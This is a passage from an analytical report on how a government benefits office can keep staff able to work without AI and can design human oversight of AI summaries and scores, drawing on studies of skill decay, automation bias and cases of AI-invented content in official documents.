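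Late entries could also distort the AI's outputs. If the benefits office's risk score rises when there is a long gap between application and decision, it might flag hundreds of people only because they applied during an outage. The office should mark manual decisions as such and check how the system scores a few of them before entering the rest.

### What only a comparison could show

The cases show that particular weaknesses exist, which is enough to justify checking for them. For example, the severed backup line is a good reason to test backup lines. But the cases can't show how much an exercise improves an office's performance, because nobody knows how the same office would have done without one.

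Comparing offices that hold exercises with offices that don't would be a less reliable way to judge the exercises than it seems. An office with a good manager and enough staff is more likely to find time for an exercise, and would probably cope better in an outage anyway, so the comparison could make exercises look more effective than they are. It could also make them look less effective, because an office may start holding exercises after a series of failures, and its old equipment will keep failing.

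An agency with many local offices could get a fairer answer by choosing at random which ones hold an exercise. Suppose it has 40 offices and picks 20 this way to hold an AI-off day in the spring. In the autumn, it switches off the AI for a day in all 40 without warning and gives everyone the same kind of closed files, none of which either group has seen. The difference between the two groups in correct decisions per official is an estimate of the spring exercise's effect.

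Forty offices may be too few to detect a small improvement. Suppose an official decides an average of 3.6 applications a day by hand, and the standard deviation of office averages is about 0.8. With 20 offices in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 0.7 applications a day, or 20%. If an exercise raised output by only 10%, as the restored worksheet might in the benefits office, the agency would need about 80 offices in each group for the same chance of detecting it.

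A real outage could test whether fallback exercises work. When a national AI supplier goes down, all of an agency's offices lose the service at once, whether or not they have held an exercise yet. If the agency drew lots to decide which offices held exercises first, and each office recorded its manual decisions, the agency can compare the two groups' output and errors without arranging a separate test. Few agencies could run exercises everywhere in the same month, so most would have to stagger them anyway.

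## Keeping staff able to do the work unaided

An AI-off exercise can reveal that newcomers in the benefits office struggle with payslips, but one or two such days a year probably won't maintain a difficult skill, which takes regular practice. How much practice an office needs, and who should do it, depends on which skills fade and how fast.

### Which parts of a task fade first

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the dials and handle the controls, but they had got much worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and picturing where the aircraft was.

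Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. They put 16 airline pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off different systems. The pilots' navigation was worse than their hand flying, which was a little rusty but mostly sound. Without the computer that tracks the aircraft's position and steers it along the route, seven of the 16 misjudged the point for abandoning the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the navigation tasks without a significant error.

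All but one of the pilots could still tune the old radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science.

A caseworker who returns to manual work will probably remember how to open a file and enter a decision. She is more likely to have lost the habit of building a picture of the applicant as she reads, which helps her notice a month with no payslip or a rent that doesn't match the bank statement. This is an inference from aviation, but it is worrying because casework consists almost entirely of the kind of thinking that faded in the pilots.

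### Why watching does not replace practice

Pilots who supervise automation may find it hard to stay in practice by following each step, because their minds wander. Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer on, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and the wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors.

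People who supervise automation attentively may keep some of their skill. But the evidence is a correlation among 16 pilots, which can't show that mind-wandering caused their errors, and nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation. Casner and colleagues also doubted that people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

Recruits may never gain the skills that veterans are slowly losing. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) distinguishes people who use AI to apply a skill they already have from people who are still forming it. Learning research suggests that the effort of recalling material and correcting one's own mistakes helps people learn. A recruit who starts from a finished AI summary skips much of that effort.

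A veteran who is out of practice and a recruit who never learned the work can produce identical output while the AI is running, but they need different help. The veteran may need only a refresher, while the recruit needs teaching from the beginning. Casner and colleagues found that pilots still flew well by hand, but they stress that this depends on having mastered the skill first, so the finding is no reassurance about the recruit.

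### The dispute over colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of skill decay from AI concerns doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

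The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

But the AI may not have caused the decline. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found less. He also questioned whether people with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, rather than just changing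 their habits.

A change in the mix of patients doesn't explain the fall as easily. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

A less-noticed result from the later period supports the sceptics. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, which was higher than their unaided rate at the time but lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. The difference from the earlier rate was not statistically significant. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, their rate with AI should have been at least as high as before. A heavier schedule could have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues interpreted the result differently, suggesting that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with the unaided work of doctors whom AI has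 already made worse.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in doctors' polyp detection after they stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but after they stopped using it, their rate did not differ significantly from their original rate.

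The two results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. That would not help the benefits office much, because an outage would happen while officials were routinely using AI, as the Polish doctors were. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a decline, since its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

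Other evidence has not settled the matter. Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection held up over three years of AI use, which a commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called reassuring. But doctors also gain experience in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats the Polish result as only a "signal", meaning a finding that needs testing. That seems right, although Sánchez reports finding direct evidence in only one study and overlooks the Norwegian trial.

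### Experiments with language models

Research on language models mostly tests people soon after they have used one. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues asked 354 people to solve 15 fraction problems. About half could consult GPT-5 for the first 12, then lost access without warning. On the last three, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

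The comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak solvers in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 43 people from the control group but only six from the AI group. A second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone before the AI became available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

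In the second experiment, people who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to begin with.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions. The control group had just practised on the earlier problems, which many in the AI group had not really done, and skipping carried no penalty. The experiments are therefore better evidence of missed practice and reduced effort than of the decay of an old skill.

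Trials of people learning a new task are closer to the recruit's situation. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) draws its main experimental support from Shen and Tamkin, who had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar task with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and had not finished the task significantly faster.

Fan describes experiments that reached conflicting results:

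- Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 school pupils a GPT-4 maths tutor. Practice scores rose 48%, but later unaided exam scores fell 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm in the exam.
- Barcaui found that students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later.
- Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a supervised experiment with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. People who asked for explanations gained most.

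*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that experiments like these do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. None of the studies described here tested caseworkers, tax officials or other civil servants, so an office should treat them as a reason to test how well its own staff work unaided, not as a prediction of the results.

An agency will have to test its staff without the AI to know how well they can work unaided. In the logic puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did systematically better while using AI than they did alone afterwards.

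### Five ways to keep a skill

No study described here compares ways of preserving skill in an office, so the comparison below relies on reasoning from the benefits office's invented figures. Its 40 officials each work 250 seven-hour days a year. With AI, an official decides 7.5 applications a day, or one every 56 minutes. By hand, a practised official decides four a day, or one every 105 minutes, so each manual case takes 49 minutes longer. A recruit decides 2.5 a day by hand, and the office hires four recruits a year.

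| Method | Extra hours a year | Who keeps the skill | How loss would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share: everyone does 5% of cases by hand | 3,063 | Everyone, if 5% is enough | Manual cases take longer or contain more errors |
| Rotation: everyone works by hand for one week a quarter | 2,613 | Everyone, with gaps of about three months | The first day of each stint is much slower than the last |
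| Induction: recruits work by hand for their first 60 days | 1,120 | Recruits gain it, then may lose it | Only in a later retest |
| Simulated cases: everyone spends two hours a month on closed files | 960, plus preparation | Everyone, for the kinds of case included | Marks fall against known answers |
| Reserve: eight people do 5% of their cases by hand | 613 | Eight people | The reserve slows down, or members leave and nobody replaces them |

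A fixed share works only if officials can't choose the cases, because busy officials will pick short files. The Polish centres avoided this by switching the AI on and off by date. The office's case system could withhold the summary, score and draft letter for a random one in 20 applications. Applications with short deadlines should be exempt until the office knows that its manual decisions are sound.

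Five per cent may be too little unaided practice. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their unaided results still fell. If the cause was skill decay, even frequent practice didn't prevent it. But the cause may have been workload or a change of habits, in which case the study doesn't show how much practice people need.

Rotation gives officials enough consecutive days to rebuild their concentration, but their skills can fade between turns. The 1971 experiment found serious decay in pilots' thinking skills after four months, so working by hand for one week a quarter would be better than one month a year, although the hours are about the same. According to Casner and colleagues, aviation rules let pilots fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but pilots lose the right to fly on instruments, which takes more thought, after only six months.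 An office could start with monthly practice and lengthen the interval only if results don't decline.

Manual induction is the only one of the five methods designed to create the skill, so an office that drops it will eventually have no skill for the other methods to preserve. Because it also needs someone who can teach the work, the best time to introduce it is while experienced staff are still there.

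Simulated cases put no applicant at risk, and they can include rare problems that an official might not meet in a year of live work. But the cases have to vary, because an office that reuses the same ten files will only train people to recognize those files. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the warnings for failed instruments in a flight simulator. Pilots who had practised such failures in their regular training did no better than the rest, possibly because that training repeats a few familiar faults.

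### Everyone or a reserve of eight

The least and most costly schemes give very different protection in an outage. This comparison assumes that 5% practice keeps an official at four manual decisions a day, and that anyone without practice falls to the recruits' rate of 2.5. It also assumes that 30 of the day's 300 applications involve an eviction, as in the exercise files, and that overtime adds 30 decisions a day once the AI returns.

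| | Everyone does 5% by hand | A reserve of eight does 5% by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Manual cases in a normal year | 3,750 | 750 |
| Extra hours a year | 3,063 | 613 |
| Decisions a day in an outage | 160 | 112: 32 by the reserve, 80 by the others |
| Backlog after three days | 420 | 564 |
| Working days to clear the backlog | 14 | 19 |

The reserve's 32 decisions would just cover the day's 30 evictions, provided the other officials search the files and pass on every eviction they find. If one member is on holiday, the reserve can decide only 28, and two tenants go without a decision that day. A reserve of ten would take 766 hours a year and could still cover all 30 evictions with two people away.

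The other 80 decisions are less dependable. At the newcomers' error rate in the AI-off exercise, 24 of them would be wrong. That rate is unreliable, though, because of the tiny sample and the missing worksheet. The office might do better to have unpractised officials gather the evidence and leave the decisions to the reserve, even though the backlog would grow faster.

Training everyone takes 2,450 more hours a year than training a reserve of eight, and lets the office make 48 more decisions on each day of an outage. Making those 48 decisions later with AI would take about 45 hours. Judged by output alone, training everyone would save as many hours as it takes only if outages totalled roughly 55 days a year, which no office should expect.

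The better reason to train everyone is that officials have to judge AI summaries whenever the AI is in use, and a reserve of eight can't read every file. Whether doing 5% of their work manually makes officials better at judging summaries is unknown. The office could test this by giving half its officials that share of manual work for six months and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

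Spreading practice thinly could also fail altogether. Suppose doing 5% of cases by hand is too little, and everyone in the wider scheme falls to 2.5 decisions a day anyway. The whole office would then manage 100 a day. The same 3,063 hours would let each of the eight reservists do a quarter of her cases by hand. If that kept them well practised, the office would manage 112 a day.

A sensible starting point is manual induction for every recruit, a reserve of ten, and a two-hour session of simulated cases each quarter for the other 30 officials. By the same figures, this takes about 2,100 hours a year, or 3% of the office's working time. The reserve should include some younger officials, because the eight longest-serving people could all retire within a few years.

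van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators. The benefits office would need a lot of manual cases to do this well. If it rechecked 300 manual decisions every six months, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 8% to 15%. The reserve of eight makes only 375 manual decisions in that time, so the office would have to recheck most of them. Simulated cases, which already have agreed answers, would be cheaper to mark.

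### Skills that an office can let go

The argument against all this practice is that people have always let skills lapse when a tool did the job better. Van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation" and compare it with the use of calculators and autopilot. A doctor who uses AI to spot polyps may put less effort into scanning each image and more into reaching the hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this does harm only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

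People could safely give up doing arithmetic by hand because a calculator almost never gives a wrong answer to a correctly entered sum, and anyone can borrow another one. A summariser that drops every page after the fortieth is neither reliable nor easy to replace. Autopilot is a less comforting comparison, because the pilots navigated so badly without their computer. Whether airlines should pay for more practice with the old radio equipment also depends on how often pilots will need it.

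The benefits office can apply the argument to each task. A skill may be worth practising if losing it would leave someone harmed before help arrived, such as finding an eviction notice in a long file. It may also be worth practising if officials need it to notice an error that no other check would catch, such as knowing what medical evidence should be in a disability case. Writing letters from scratch meets neither condition, because the office has templates.

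Even then, the office may not need regular practice. It can give the task, with written instructions, to four officials who haven't done it for a year and see whether they reach an acceptable standard within the maximum tolerable outage. If they can use the restored worksheet to convert weekly wages to monthly ones correctly within ten minutes, the office should keep the worksheet and stop drilling the sum. If they still overlook a missing payslip after a full day, the office should keep practising that check. But when officials need a skill to catch AI errors, they must meet the standard on the first file, because nobody tells them to get the instructions out when the AI fails silently.

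The office should repeat the test every year with different people. Four officials who once did the work by hand may pass easily while four recruits fail, and each year more of the staff will never have done it by hand.

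## How officials treat AI advice, and how the order of work changes it

An official who can still work out an income from payslips may not bother when an AI summary already includes a figure. Experiments have raised the worry that people accept whatever AI recommends, but also the seemingly contradictory worry that they accept its advice only when it matches what they already think.

### Advice that fits what officials already think

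*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In all three experiments, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The first experiment had 605 participants, the second had 904, and the third had 1,345, all civil servants.

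Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that they had found no automation bias. But their comparison shows only that participants deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert. The result would have looked the same if participants had trusted mistaken advice from both equally, and far too much.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective acceptance, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits what one already believes.

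Ordinary participants accepted advice selectively, but the civil servants showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination at the time because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, was still fresh. This is plausible, but the researchers offered the explanation after seeing the result.

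*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) did find a version of it among officials. The researchers asked 124 Dutch police officers to read up to three short scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and choose between two places to intercept the suspects. They knew from earlier interviews which place officers would favour. For example, officers expect cash machine robbers to head for the motorway because they usually flee in fast cars. A mock AI system recommended either the favoured place or the other one, with or without a short explanation.

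Officers rated their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust was 0.38 points higher when the advice fitted their professional judgement (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explaining the advice made no detectable difference.

Selten and colleagues found that officers trusted AI advice less when it went against their own judgement, but still rated their trust in it between 4.7 and 5.0 on average, above the midpoint of the scale. This is a weaker result than the paper's conclusion that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought. The effect on behaviour may also be small. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of following the AI, so a gap of 0.38 points implies odds only about 10% higher. That would raise an even chance of following the advice to 52%.

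The full effect on choices could be larger, since advice can sway people without changing how much they say they trust it. A group of officers who chose without AI could have helped measure this, but Selten and colleagues left that group out of their analysis. The scenarios also had no correct answer, so nobody can tell whether officers were right to reject the AI's advice.

Selective acceptance would still be a serious problem in the invented benefits office. Suppose an official suspects that self-employed applicants hide income. She accepts a high risk score for a self-employed plumber without opening the bank statements, then blames a low score for the next one on a bad model. She regularly overrules the AI and sincerely believes she is checking it, but she never catches its errors when they match her suspicion.

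### A biased adviser and 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's research centre tested whether people would stop an AI system from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking workers in Italy and Germany. Their fields involve making decisions about applicants, though they are not officials.

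Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

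Participants followed neither system closely. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by following either system's advice.

The advice nevertheless changed who got picked. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias. This happened even though the researchers had told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

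Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The behaviour seems to have been a bit of both, because participants ignored most of the advice but their decisions still moved towards it. In an office that makes 75,000 decisions a year, a biased score that changed only one decision in fifty would affect 1,500 people, without any single official noticing that she was following it.

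EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim follows from the experiment, but the second needs qualifying. The professionals ignored so much of the generic AI's advice that they probably discriminated less than it would have by itself.

### Why the results clash

Much of the disagreement about automation bias seems to come from who takes part in the studies. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used crowd workers, who are paid small sums online for each task and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more gave experts a task unlike their own work.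 Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on realistic tasks.

The count is rough, since five, two and three add up to ten, not nine. The studies also differ in task difficulty. Most of those that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present, and people rely on AI more on hard tasks. Still, it makes sense that somebody with nothing at stake would do the minimum.

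Officials can be tempted to leave AI errors uncorrected to save effort. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a favourable view of AI. In the benefits office, accepting a draft letter takes one click and correcting it means rewriting a paragraph, so a busy official has much the same incentive as those crowd workers to let a mistake through.

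It also matters whether officials have evidence of their own. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a real silent failure at a child welfare hotline in the United States. Staff used a tool that scored the risk to each child, and a technical fault made it show wrong scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information from the call itself as well as the score, whereas an official who reads only an AI summary has nothing to compare it with.

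In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line officials who used algorithmic tools, and the findings were also fairly reassuring. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. But interviews are a poor way to find automation bias, because people can't report errors they didn't notice.

The reassuring results may not hold over time. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias mainly occurs in fields that have used highly reliable systems for years. Officials who used a mock system for a few minutes had no time to get used to it being right, and they might well check its output less after two years of accurate summaries.

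The experiments on officials described above all used scores or recommendations, which a person can accept or reject whole, whereas a summary can be partly right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's fluent, confident wording makes errors hard to detect. Experiments with a choice between two road junctions may therefore be a poor guide to how officials treat summaries.

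### Unchecked AI text in official documents

In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group barred supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from an internet search. In a letter to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee in January 2026, he apologised and said the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot. Two days later, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons she no longer had confidence in him, and he retired the same week.

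The invented match was only one of several inaccuracies in the force's case, and the advisory group might have barred the fans without it. But the chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, found signs of confirmation bias in how the force had gathered its evidence. People who wanted the ban had little reason to look up a match that supported it, although checking a list of fixtures would have taken two minutes. The advisory group had even less reason to doubt the match, because it read about it in a police report, with nothing to show that the sentence had come from a chatbot.

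In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consultancy Deloitte of the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The department later published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its contract, which was worth about 440,000 Australian dollars in total. The department said that the findings and recommendations still stood.

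Rudge caught the errors partly because he recognised a colleague's name on a book she had never written. Anyone at the department could have found the same fault without his expertise by patiently looking up the references. Invented references and matches are among the easier AI errors to expose, because a checker only has to find out whether the reference or match exists. A report that leaves out an inconvenient judgment would be less likely to make the news, so the known cases are a poor guide to which errors are common.

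### Deciding before seeing the advice

In a decide-first procedure, the official must assess the evidence and record her judgement before she sees the AI's advice. Comparing that judgement with her final decision shows whether the advice changed her mind.

Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view. They cite studies in which forming a view first led to more appropriate use of the AI and more accurate decisions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) worked with 199 people to test several designs that make people think, including one that has them decide before seeing the AI's advice. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less.

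Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. An office that has officials record their own answer first could therefore replace some automation bias with algorithm aversion, so it should count how often they reject correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice.

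Recording a view before seeing AI advice does not fully protect people from being misled by it. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. They measured automation bias at 7%, counting the cases in which an expert gave up a correct estimate after wrong advice.

Selective acceptance, where officials accept AI advice when it matches their own view, may be the biggest difficulty. An official who writes down a mistaken view before seeing the AI's answer may want to defend it. If the AI agrees, she feels confirmed, and if it disagrees, she may decide that the AI is wrong again. The procedure should therefore specify what happens after a disagreement. It could require her to find the page in the file that settles the point, or to pass the case to a colleague who has seen neither answer, rather than choose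 a side herself.

How much time officials lose when AI output is hidden until they have decided depends on the type of output. Hiding a risk score adds almost no time, although officials can infer the score if an application arrives marked for a closer check. Hiding the summary adds much more, because officials would have to read every file first, which would slow the benefits office to its manual rate of 160 decisions a day.

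A less time-consuming version builds on the scheme in which everyone decides a random one in 20 applications by hand to stay in practice. Once the official has decided, the case system can reveal the summary, and she might spend five minutes comparing it with her own reading of the case. She has just read the whole file, so she is the person best placed to notice if the summary has left out a medical letter. The office would get 15 such comparisons a day. If a fault affected three files in ten, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one of the first day's 15 files had it.

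### A second reviewer

When an AI system identifies somebody by their face or other physical features, the EU AI Act already requires two people to verify the result before the organisation acts on it, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

Adding a second person does not necessarily reduce errors in using automation. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Both members of a crew look at the same display, and each may assume that the other is checking.

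Suppose each official in a benefits office misses 30% of errors. If two officials judge each case independently, they will both miss about 9% of errors. But if both read an AI summary that covers only the first forty pages of the case file, both will miss every letter after that, and the second signature will only make the decision look safer. The second reviewer should therefore get the file but not the summary or the first official's decision.

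An independent second decision on ten refusals a day would take 17.5 hours at 105 minutes a file, the work of two and a half officials. Refusals are a sensible place to start because a wrong one can leave someone homeless. The office would need a separate sample of approvals to find out whether it was overpaying.

### Written reasons

Offices often ask officials for a written reason when they reject the AI's advice, which makes rejecting it more work than accepting it. This seems a reasonable way to discourage careless overrides, but the annotation experiment suggests that the extra work would lead people to let more errors through. Asking for a reason whether officials accept or reject the advice removes that difference.

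The wording of the rule also matters, because an official can paste a reason like "I agree with the summary" into every case. A reason like "Six payslips, pages 12 to 17, average £1,340 a month" is hard to write without opening the file, though the official could ask a language model to write it. At two minutes a decision, the rule would add ten hours of work a day at the benefits office. No experiment described here tests written reasons with officials, so an office should try the rule with half its staff before applying it to everyone.

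In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals in the Commission's study, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. An official who believes her managers want her to accept AI advice quickly will probably find a reason to accept it each time.

### Personal accountability

Making people answer for their decisions can reduce automation bias. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Students who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of both kinds of error that automation bias produces.

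An office has to choose carefully what it holds officials accountable for. If it holds them accountable for how many cases they close, they will feel pressure to accept the AI's summaries. They will feel the same pressure if they get into trouble for mistakenly overriding the AI but can blame it when they mistakenly accept its output.

It is also unfair to blame people for errors they could not have caught. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists self-control, suitable intentions and access to the relevant facts among the conditions for an effective overseer, and ties effectiveness closely to moral responsibility. By that standard, an official given twelve minutes to review a sixty-page file is not really responsible for missing a letter on page 48, and the manager who set the time limit is more plausibly to blame.

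Accountability also works better if people learn how their decisions turned out. The Commission's participants complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's. Walter (2023) recommends in *Human Oversight Done Right* that decision-makers get feedback on past decisions so that they can improve. Using a system for longer does not replace this feedback. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

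### Lower caseloads

Every other change requires officials to have time. Ziadeh and Knoche report that overloaded people tend either to accept the AI's advice or to stop using it, so a heavy caseload could cause automation bias in one official and algorithm aversion in another. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, time pressure seemed to make the errors worse when pathology experts gave up correct answers, though it did not make them do so more often.

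If officials in the benefits office each decided six applications a day instead of 7.5, they would have 70 minutes for each application instead of 56, and the office would need 50 officials instead of 40. Hiring ten more officials is expensive for a gain of 14 minutes per application, and they might not spend those minutes reading the file. Lower caseloads probably make most sense when officials are also given a specific check to do in the extra time.

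The office's 40 officials have 280 working hours a day between them. By the same invented figures, the changes would cost this much:

| Change | What it adds | Main weakness | Extra hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first on every full file | A judgement untouched by the AI | Uses up nearly all the time the AI saves | 245 |
| Decide first on one file in 20 | The same, plus an early warning of silent failures | Leaves 19 files in 20 as they were | 13.5 |
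| Independent second decision on ten refusals | A check that doesn't depend on the summary | Misses wrong approvals | 17.5 |
| Written reason for every decision | Evidence that somebody opened the file | Turns into a formula | 10 |
| Half-hour monthly review with a supervisor | A reason to care about accuracy | Backfires if it rewards speed | 2 |
| Six cases a day instead of 7.5 | 14 more minutes a case | Officials may not spend them on checking | 70 |

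Having officials decide a sample of cases before they see the AI's advice looks like the best value, particularly if the office already pays for manual practice. Hiding the risk score costs even less. A second decision on refusals comes next, and the office could start with three or four refusals a day.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, so the policies give false comfort and let governments adopt flawed systems that they would otherwise struggle to justify. They also let an agency blame the official who signed off when something goes wrong.

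The EU's data protection supervisor accepts much of this, warning that simply adding a person does not ensure better outcomes and that an organisation should not use that person to deflect accountability for the system's decisions (EDPS, 2025).

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* uses a hypothetical example to explain why it is hard for people to tell which of an AI's answers are wrong. A medical AI is right in 90% of cases, and doctors are right in 80%. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients, each of whom either has a disease or doesn't, and rejects 20 of the AI's answers. If six of those 20 were wrong, she has corrected six errors and made 14 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. Her rejections improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

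This applies best when the person and the machine look at the same evidence. But the official in the benefits office can read the pages the summariser dropped, and the hotline staff could draw on what a caller had told them. Human oversight is more likely to work when officials supply missing evidence than when they only re-estimate a probability that the model already estimates better than they do.

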